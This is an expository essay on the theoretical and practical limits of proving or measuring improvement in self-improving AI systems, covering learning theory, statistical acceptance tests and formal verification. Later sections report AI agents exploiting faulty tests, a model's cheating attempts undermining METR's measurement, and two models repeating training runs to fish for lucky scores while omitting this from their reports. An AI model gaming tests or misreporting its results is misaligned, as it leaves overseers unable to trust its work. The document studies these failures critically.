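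There are sequences that no simple predictor can learn, and combining simple predictors doesn't help. A combined predictor could contain every predictor shorter than *n* bits and always follow the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far. If each bit of a sequence is the opposite of what this combined predictor predicts, the current leader is wrong at every step. Since there are finitely many short predictors, each of them must go on making mistakes forever. So no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn this sequence, even though its complexity is only slightly above *n*.

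These sequences are also extremely slow to compute. Suppose that some program prints the *n*th symbol of a sequence within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for all large enough *n*. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every such sequence, however complex. Given *n* symbols, it runs every program of at most *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps. It keeps those that match the data and have printed at least one more symbol, then predicts the next symbol from the first of them in a fixed order. Programs that print something else or stop printing eventually drop out, after which the predictions are right. A sequence that this predictor cannot learn must therefore exceed the time limit at infinitely many symbols, whichever program prints it. At the hundredth symbol, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. The same argument works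 with a limit of 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

This result may matter more to a builder of provably smart components than the impossibility theorem does. It proves that a short program eventually learns every sequence that people could realistically compute, so a very general program can still be proved capable. The program is useless in practice because after 100 symbols it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps in all. The guarantee also puts no limit on how many mistakes the program makes before it has learned a sequence.

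A version of the first theorem also applies when the predictor has to be fast. If a predictor takes a second per guess, a program can run it and output the opposite of each guess, which produces a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so the program needs hardly more than a second per symbol. No predictor can therefore learn every sequence that takes about as long to generate as its own guesses. Legg thought the way forward might be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to consider how quickly a predictor learns, though he acknowledged that this would be much harder to analyse.

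How much the opposite sequence matters depends on where the data come from. Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, so a sequence built to contradict the predictions isn't a concern for a weather program. It might be for a trading program, if rivals can work out what the program will do.

### Guarantees that rest on an assumption

The impossibility results have a more encouraging counterpart. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, describe what a Bayesian learner can guarantee. Such a learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose that one hypothesis on the list is true and starts with weight *w*. If the learner forecasts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, its total expected error, over an unlimited future, is at most

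ln(1/*w*).

The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the true ones. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is about 14. For a learner that always follows the single most likely hypothesis, the bound is 21/*w*, which is 21 million in this example. The actual error is often much smaller, but in some cases it does grow in proportion to 1/*w*. The two learners have the same components and differ only in their composition rule.

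The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, and Bayesian learning can fail badly when it isn't. Methods such as Hedge don't need this assumption, but they are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best expert. Putting every computable hypothesis on the list would make the assumption much safer, but this leads back to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. Legg and colleagues therefore see no hope for a general algorithm that can run on a computer and learn any computable data.

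In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the argument from opposite sequences to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both conditions.

Solomonoff's approach, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, tries to avoid this by relaxing the second condition. It admits programs that may stop printing, and it accepts probabilities that a computer can only approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. This larger class has a universal member, which gives every other member some weight. But a forecast is the probability of the data with the next symbol added, divided by the probability of the data alone. When both estimates are rising, their ratio can rise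 or fall. A computer can therefore produce estimates that approach the right forecast, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is.

Some researchers treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because any approximation that a computer can finish calculating loses universality, the property that made the original special. The advice to approximate it is also very weak, because for any predictor a computer can run, somebody could choose a programming language and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. He thinks it more useful to work out which assumptions a learning method makes and where they hold. In a specification for a learning component, these assumptions belong in the input condition, and the certificate is worth little if the data do not satisfy them.

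### Rice's theorem and programs built for checking

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, so the theorem covers almost every question about what programs do.

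*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether a program ever outputs the letter X. If a checker could always decide this, it could also decide whether any program *M* stops on a given input. We could give the checker a new program that runs *M* on that input without showing its output, then prints an X. The new program prints an X exactly when *M* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve. The same argument applies to harmful outputs, if someone can define them.

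Gödel's and Turing's theorems show that no single method answers every question about AI systems powerful enough for general intelligence, but they don't show that a particular question about a particular system has no answer. For example, if a designer puts a program inside another that cuts it off after a million steps, the designer can easily prove that the combined program will stop, however powerful the inner one is. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorems that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will behave in irreducibly unpredictable ways.

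Melo and colleagues reply that a designer does not have to judge arbitrary programs, which was also the answer for Conway's Life. They would start from a finite set of models and operations that are proved acceptable, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. An acceptable system must always stop, and a "judge function" must approve its output for each input. The judge function is a program that encodes what people want, and they assume somebody has already written it.

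Some combinations of programs that always stop are also certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always does the same amount of arithmetic, so it stops, and so does a finite chain of such networks. But a loop can run forever even if every step in it stops. For example, a loop that subtracts 2 from a number until it reaches 0 ends after five steps if it starts from 10, but if it starts from 7, it goes from 1 to −1 and never ends. An agent that keeps calling a language model until it considers its task complete has the same structure. Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or some other mechanism, that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. This works, but the guarantee then depends on that mechanism, because proving that each part stops does not prove that the loop does.

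They also suggest subtracting from the system's reward a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible gain. This safeguard is weaker because it stops the system only if the system reliably acts to maximise the resulting reward.

The judge's approval of each part is even harder to extend to the whole. Suppose a judge function approves any hotel booking under $500, and an assistant makes ten such bookings for the same night. The judge approves each one, but the customer ends up with ten rooms instead of one. To prevent this, the judge has to examine all the bookings together.

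Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that runs the judge function on the system's final output and replaces anything it rejects with a stock answer that the judge function accepts. If the system and the judge function both finish running, every output will pass, even if the system is an opaque neural network. But the filter doesn't use proofs about the parts, and it doesn't guarantee competence, since a system that gave the stock answer to every question would also pass.

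They also say that once a system is sure to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, because a tester could in principle try them all. That number may still be enormous. A small image of 784 black or white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that no automatic check can work for all programs that accept inputs of any length, even if every one of them always stops. For any program *M*, write a second program that takes a number *t*, runs *M* for *t* steps, and outputs 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. The second program always stops. But a check that could always decide whether such a program ever outputs 1 could also decide whether *M* stops, which no program can do for every *M*. A designer who wants an automatic check must therefore limit the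 inputs as well as the running time. Otherwise, the designer needs a proof for the particular program, like the one Drămnesc and colleagues have for their sorting routine, which accepts lists of any length.

### What self-improvement can and cannot change

*A Relative-Computability Theory* also sets a limit on self-improvement. Suppose an agent can rewrite everything about itself, including the part that designs its improvements. A single fixed program can still simulate the whole process by treating the agent's changing code as data. So anything the agent becomes able to decide was already computable from the information sources it had. If those sources are ordinary computer systems, no amount of rewriting will let the agent solve the halting problem. A new source of information might let it decide more, even if its code stayed the same.

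This limit leaves much room for improvement. An agent could keep storing answers it had worked out slowly, and so answer more and more questions immediately, without deciding anything that was not computable before. The third premise, that a system can build components more competent than its own, needs only practical gains of this kind. The theorem doesn't rule them out or limit how fast they come.

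Blum's speedup theorem also implies that some components have no fastest possible version. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for any speedup, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all large enough inputs. With an exponential speedup, if one program needs 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps on a large enough input, a second needs at most a million and a third at most 20. Each faster program may need larger inputs before its advantage appears. No valid proof can show that a component for such a problem is the fastest possible, because a faster one always exists.

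Blum constructed such problems for the purpose, using an argument related to the one about opposite sequences. Many ordinary problems do have best solutions, such as the smallest sorting network for nine inputs. Blum's theorem also gives no general method for finding the faster programs, and Hutter's fastest algorithm shows that some of them cannot be proved both correct and that fast. On large inputs, Hutter's algorithm takes little more than five times as long as any program that has the required proof and a time bound that is quick to calculate. But on one of Blum's problems, some programs are exponentially faster than Hutter's algorithm. Those programs cannot have such a proof with a bound close to their real running time, so a machine that searched for such proofs would never adopt them.

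A learner may also become fully competent without having any proof of it. *A Relative-Computability Theory* studies how a learner that can question a teacher could tell when it no longer needs the teacher. Suppose the teacher has a secret rule that adds up some, all or none of a number's last three binary digits and checks whether the total is odd, which gives eight possible rules. The learner can identify the right one by asking about 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100 in binary), because each answer shows whether one digit counts. It then provably knows the teacher's reply for every whole number.

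Three other questions might not be enough. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and is told "even, odd, odd", the rule could be to add the last two digits or to look only at the third digit from the right, and these give different answers for 1. Testing can therefore prove competence on infinitely many inputs, but only if the tester knows what kinds of rule are possible and which questions tell them apart. The paper proves that no procedure can always work out a sufficient set of questions from the code of the possible rules, even if there are only two rules and both are programs that always stop.

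Experiments with similar rules on 8, 12 or 16 digits measured how much it helps to know which questions to ask. In one set of 600 trials, most inputs came from a quarter of the possible ones. Learners that knew which questions to ask became certain of the rule after 12 answers on average. Others dismissed the teacher once their predictions had stopped changing, and in 193 of the trials they were then wrong on more than 2 per cent of inputs. A third group tested themselves on fresh examples and dismissed the teacher only if they got every one right. None of them dismissed the teacher while they were still wrong on more than 2 per cent of inputs, but they used 1,033 answers on average, and in 12 per cent of the trials they never dismissed the teacher. They did not learn from the answers they used for testing, so a better statistical method could probably use fewer.

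## Can measured improvement replace proved improvement?

A system that cannot prove a change is good can try it out and keep it if the results improve. Nivel and colleagues built AERA, their dialogue-learning system, to work this way. It grows from a small "seed" of code by adding and dropping components while it runs. Its makers do not expect it to behave optimally, because it never has enough knowledge or computing power. They also limit it to jobs where some unpredictability is acceptable, since AERA may respond differently to the same situation once it has learned more.

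AERA cannot rewrite the code that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues imposed this limit because a system that could edit that code might remove the constraints its designers had set. The Gödel machine has no such protected part because it needs a proof before it changes anything, including its goal, but a system that relies on measurement has to keep something fixed to measure against.

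### Goertzel's fixed tester

Goertzel drew the line between fixed and changeable parts more exactly in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). He sketched a design, which he later called GOLEM ("goal-oriented learning meta-architecture"), that was meant to keep pursuing the same goals while it rewrote itself. A friend had joked that such a machine needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep reminding it of its goals.

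GOLEM can replace its operating program, which controls what it does, and its predictor, which estimates where a candidate operating program would lead. It can also replace its searcher, which looks for better programs, including better searchers. Three parts stay fixed:

- The goal evaluator sits outside the system and scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal.
- The tester checks candidate predictors against the system's stored history, to see how well each would have forecast what happened.
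- The metaprogram runs the searches and installs the best programs they find.

Suppose GOLEM runs a city's water supply. The tester gives the highest score to the predictor that would have best forecast the shortages of past years. That predictor then forecasts what would happen under each candidate operating program, and the metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score from the goal evaluator. The tester therefore checks only the predictor and never tries out a new operating program. The history it uses comes from earlier, less capable programs, and a much more capable program might lead to situations that this history doesn't cover.

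Goertzel conjectured that GOLEM would provably keep its fixed parts if preserving them was one of its goals, the goal evaluator worked correctly, and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not finish it. He expected more trouble from the goal evaluator, which would have to preserve the spirit of the original goals as the world changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that rewrites its own code and tests each new version. It consists of coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with code that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

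1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Let the parent examine the records of its own test attempts, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and give it more tasks if it does well.
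4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and changing a few lines of code at a time. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best.

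Keeping weaker agents was useful, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Progress was slower in a version that always modified the latest agent, and it soon levelled off in one where the original agent made all the modifications. This last comparison is direct evidence for the third premise, since the improved agents were better than the original at producing further improvements.

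The underlying language model stayed frozen, however, so all the gains came from the code around it. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. The gains carried over to other models very unevenly. The evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23 to 33 per cent with o3-mini.

Successors have loosened some of these restrictions. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This change is sensible because a good programmer need not be good at improving itself, though Zhang and colleagues had assumed it would be. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while it works on a software problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved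 its performance in several domains.

The Polyglot results also show why a builder should be careful with the highest score. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky as well as good, so luck probably explains at least part of the drop.

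### A budget for mistakes

If a system tests 100 useless changes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, it will accept about five of them. If the tests are independent, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of accepting at least one. The remedy is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the tests, so that each useless change has a 0.05 per cent chance of passing. The chance of any false acceptance is then at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

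Wu and colleagues first posted their Statistical Gödel Machine, which works on this principle, in October 2025, and have since revised it substantially. Any method may propose a change, but the system must then freeze the new version and compare it with the old one on fresh data. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, test number *k* can have a false-acceptance rate of

5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

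This gives 2.5 per cent to the first test, 0.83 to the second and 0.42 to the third. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel.

With a probability of at least 95 per cent, every change the system accepts raises its expected score, so the score never falls during the run. This guarantee holds only if the score keeps the same meaning throughout and the system cannot alter the tests or the budget. It does not ensure progress, because a system that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

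One of the tests works like a series of bets. In each round, the old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen task. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets, say, a fifth of its stake on the new version each round. The stake grows by a fifth if only the new version succeeds and shrinks by a fifth if only the old one does. When a change is useless, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. A 5 per cent test can therefore accept the change when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 17 wins. For the tenth change under the shared budget, the stake must reach 2,200, which takes at least 43 wins.

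Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that calculates integrals. The system could change one setting, and its score was the share of 36 integrals that came out accurately enough. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run:

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening on eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
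| Screening, then a separate 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test from the shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Fresh data prevented the mistakes here, and sharing the budget only added work. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, quick screening made no mistakes either and reached the same final score with less than a third of the comparisons.

### The improvements it misses

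A strict test also rejects good changes. In one set of simulations, useful changes made the new version win 52.5 or 55 per cent of the comparisons. Each run offered about 18 such changes, and the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted 0.3 of them on average, compared with 1.3 for separate 5 per cent tests. It lost about three quarters of the total improvement as a result. It made a false acceptance in 0.15 per cent of runs, compared with nearly 4 per cent for the separate tests, but almost all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes that made no difference. When the larger improvements won 62.5 per cent of comparisons instead of 55, it accepted 5.0 per run and the separate tests accepted 5.4.

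A better test could catch only some of the improvements the system missed. At the tenth attempt, with a limit of 512 comparisons, the system had a 4.6 per cent chance of confirming a change that wins 55 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test with the same limit and the same share of the budget could do better than 14.6 per cent. Smaller improvements need more data to confirm. By one of their formulas, about 3,700 comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of confirming a gain of ten percentage points at the tenth attempt. For a gain of one point, the figure is about 370,000.

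They also tried the method on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The first proposal was to continue training with smaller adjustments. In 25,000 comparisons, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old one alone 954 times, so the system installed the new version. A second proposal, trained from the installed network, had appeared 0.4 percentage points more accurate during development. On fresh comparisons, it alone was right 401 times and the installed network alone 405 times, so the system rejected it. A final check on other photographs supported both decisions. The accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, while the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. Two decisions are too few to show how often the method goes wrong on real networks.

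Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of their earlier results, on another set of images and a simulated moon lander, as certified improvements. The average gains were positive, but the statistical bounds did not rule out a loss.

Improvement under such a budget may eventually stop. A theorem shows that if each test uses a limited number of fresh win-or-lose comparisons and the tests' shares of the budget add up to a fixed total, an endless run will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. It gives no useful estimate of when the last change will come. A system might escape this limit by collecting more evidence for each test, but it cannot start a new budget and keep the original guarantee.

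### Gamed tests and rare disasters

Careful statistics cannot make up for a bad test. Zhang and colleagues think language models have probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training, which could make an agent score higher than it would on new problems. They also warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated self-modification could make unsafe behaviour worse with each generation.

Keeping a test fixed prevents an agent from rewriting it, but the agent can still exploit its flaws, as Vaid's agents did with faulty programming tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes how cheating made one measurement almost meaningless. METR, an evaluation organisation, tried to estimate how long a software task could be, in hours of human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half the time. Counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting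 them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures reliable. More tasks would have narrowed the margin but not settled how to count the cheating.

Rare disasters are hard to detect even with an honest agent and a good test. Suppose a change makes a database assistant better at ordinary requests but causes it to erase everything once in 100,000 requests. A test with 25,000 requests has a 78 per cent chance of containing no such failure. The test would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. Even then, a score that only counts successes would treat the erased database as one more wrong answer, and the assistant's other gains could outweigh it. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. A builder who fears this disaster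 might do better to prove that the assistant can never issue the erase command, and measure everything else.

### Can AI researchers vouch for their own results?

Automatic tests scored the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, so the agents did not report on their own success. But an AI system that does research has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, so its own judgement becomes part of the measurement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested such work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen it.

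On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If such scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 repeats will be nearly two points too high on average. The models' recorded reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were.

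Wu and colleagues' separation of proposal from confirmation would catch this error. Someone else could freeze the finished method, run it again on fresh random choices, and ignore every score the inventor collected. But the check works only if the inventor cannot choose which of the new runs to report.

Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training also failed to match it fully, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as finding one. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast, and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents can already make progress on research tasks with easily checked results, but that the results of much AI research are harder to check. Early evidence from its two case studies suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

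## What does a proof about a design leave unproved?

A proof that a database assistant can never issue the erase command would cover every possible request, which no test can do. But the proof would be about a formal model of the assistant and a formal specification of what counts as erasing, so the data could be lost even if the proof contained no mistake. The assistant could meet the specification and still destroy the data by overwriting every record with blanks. Or a clean-up program on the same computer, which the model left out, could delete the data along with other old files when the disk is full.

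The fourth premise, that proof is the right test of a design, therefore holds only if the specification matches what people want and the model matches the machine and its surroundings. The proof does not establish either of these conditions.

### Two bugs in a verified program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that any data under a gigabyte come back unchanged after compression and decompression. In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described how an AI agent tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Kirancodes had first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code had no bugs and give up. In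 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that reads the header of an archive. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. Ordinary unzip software first compares the listed size with the size of the file. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip, so the gap was in the specification, which didn't require the program to handle a false header without crashing.

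The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every program written in Lean. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may then write far more than that. The proofs didn't cover this bug because they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

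Even the theorem about decompression proves less than it seems to, because it would also hold for a program that "compressed" files by copying them. lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format, but someone had to think of those properties before they could be proved.

### What the proofs of seL4 and CompCert assume

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and lets other programs communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does only what its abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or writes outside its own memory. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each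 line of code.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, so it no longer had to assume the compiler was correct there, but it still assumed the hardware was. That assumption can fail in some memory chips, where reading one row very rapidly can flip bits in the next row without any instruction to change them. The proof also doesn't cover how long operations take, so a hostile program might learn another program's secrets by timing the kernel.

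The proof has still been useful despite these gaps. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme director Nora Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others.

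Researchers testing the CompCert compiler found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages. They did find some in the front end, which had no proof at the time, and another caused by an omission in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, which can go no lower than −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

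Csmith and the attack on lean-zip both found bugs just outside what the proofs covered. A builder who took the fourth premise to mean that proof can replace testing would have missed all of them.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Two classic papers argued that program verification could not do what its advocates hoped. The earlier one, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, looked for mistakes, restated it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere, rather than because of a long chain of formal steps. This process can be slow. Eleven years passed before anyone found the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. In another case, an American and a Japanese group exchanged proofs of contradictory results, and neither could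 find the other's mistake. The Japanese group conceded only when a third group confirmed the American result.

They argued that nobody would do this for a program because the proofs are too long and dull to read, so people must either accept them blindly or reject them. They predicted that a programmer who submitted 20,000 lines of real code to an automatic verifier would never see the answer "VERIFIED".

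Allan Pomerantz, a business manager, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the article had explained why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. Lamport also replied with a *Letter to the Editor*. On his page about it, he credits the article with excellent observations but objects that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts wanted.

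Proof checkers have since resolved most of the objection. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described now applies to the checker's small kernel instead of to each proof, and thousands of people use that kernel and can examine it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean's kernel has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Mathematicians now rely on such checks even for proofs too long for anyone to read.

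People can accept that a proof is correct without understanding why the theorem is true. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that if a computer verified the proof, that would very probably satisfy him too, but that he did not yet understand why the theorem was true. Such understanding may not matter for a sorting routine, but it matters more to someone who wants to use the proof as a guide to building a better component.

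The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. Deduction can establish what an algorithm does, but a running program also depends on a physical machine, whose behavior no deduction can guarantee. Fetzer concluded that no method can guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

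Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ten specialists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he had misrepresented the field, because it had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Their reply defends the field but accepts his main point. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that verifying a real program is possible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and any program, on any hardware, meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but meeting a specification that permits everything gives nobody a reason to trust the program.

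Better checkers hardly affect Fetzer's objection, because they check only the mathematics. But engineers can move the boundary between what they prove and what they assume. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates JavaScript into machine code while a program runs. The proof is about the engine's final machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, assembler or linker that produced it. It does depend on a formal description of the processor, so a faulty chip could still break the engine. It also depends on a model of the operating system in which nearly any request can fail.

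A proof about one version of a design also may not hold for another version. FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic and its partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that all three agree. The theorems apply to a slow verifier written in Lean. The fast verifier for daily use is written in C++, and the reason to trust it is that it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test, which does not prove that the two always agree.

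### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

For decades, the strongest practical argument against verification was its cost. That changed in October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the project as a way to get guarantees that used to take experts years.

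The team started from existing fuzz tests. Each test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library, and 239 of them served as entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). The proofs hold under these conditions:

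- The program runs as a single thread and contains all the library code it needs.
- It runs on a RISC-V processor, under Linux, as the model describes them.
- It has a fixed amount of memory.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing could never cover all the inputs under 64 MB, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions. A machine can write a new proof after each change, which also weakens another of De Millo and colleagues' complaints, that real programs keep changing.

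The work took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proofs, or about 750,000 for each entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is a little unfair, because the property proved here is much weaker. A decoder that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only the machine code compiled for RISC-V, which differs from the machine code the same library produces when compiled for an ordinary laptop. They leave out programs that run several threads at once and uses of the library that the fuzz tests never exercise.

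Proofs written by AI can also establish richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the unmodified machine code of libsignal, which implements the encryption of the messaging service Signal. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read past messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is only 0.4 per cent of the length of the proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code. Cryptographers had also spent decades working out precise definitions of secrecy, and few other fields have anything similar.

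### Cheap proofs and costly specifications

Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little harm there. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, and the model tries again. But if the specification is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof that the design meets it, and its output will not show the error.

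*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes two kinds of specification error. A specification that is too weak lets faulty programs pass, and an incorrect one rejects programs that work. Rejection at least alerts the programmer. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three properties that a single "verified" score hides: the verifier accepts the program, the program is tied to an actual specification, and the specification matches what the user meant. Each can fail separately. Suppose a user wants a drug dose calculator, and an AI system writes both the program and a specification that requires only that the dose be a positive number. The calculator could pass verification even if it prescribed a fatal dose to every patient.

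An Anthropic experiment shows how much it can help to know the rule in advance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs, cases where software had broken a rule its designers expected it to follow. One of Claude Mythos 5's methods was to try to write an informal proof that the code was correct. With this method it found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Part of the improvement must come from the hint itself, since the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, and in ordinary use nobody knows which of a program's many unwritten rules to supply.

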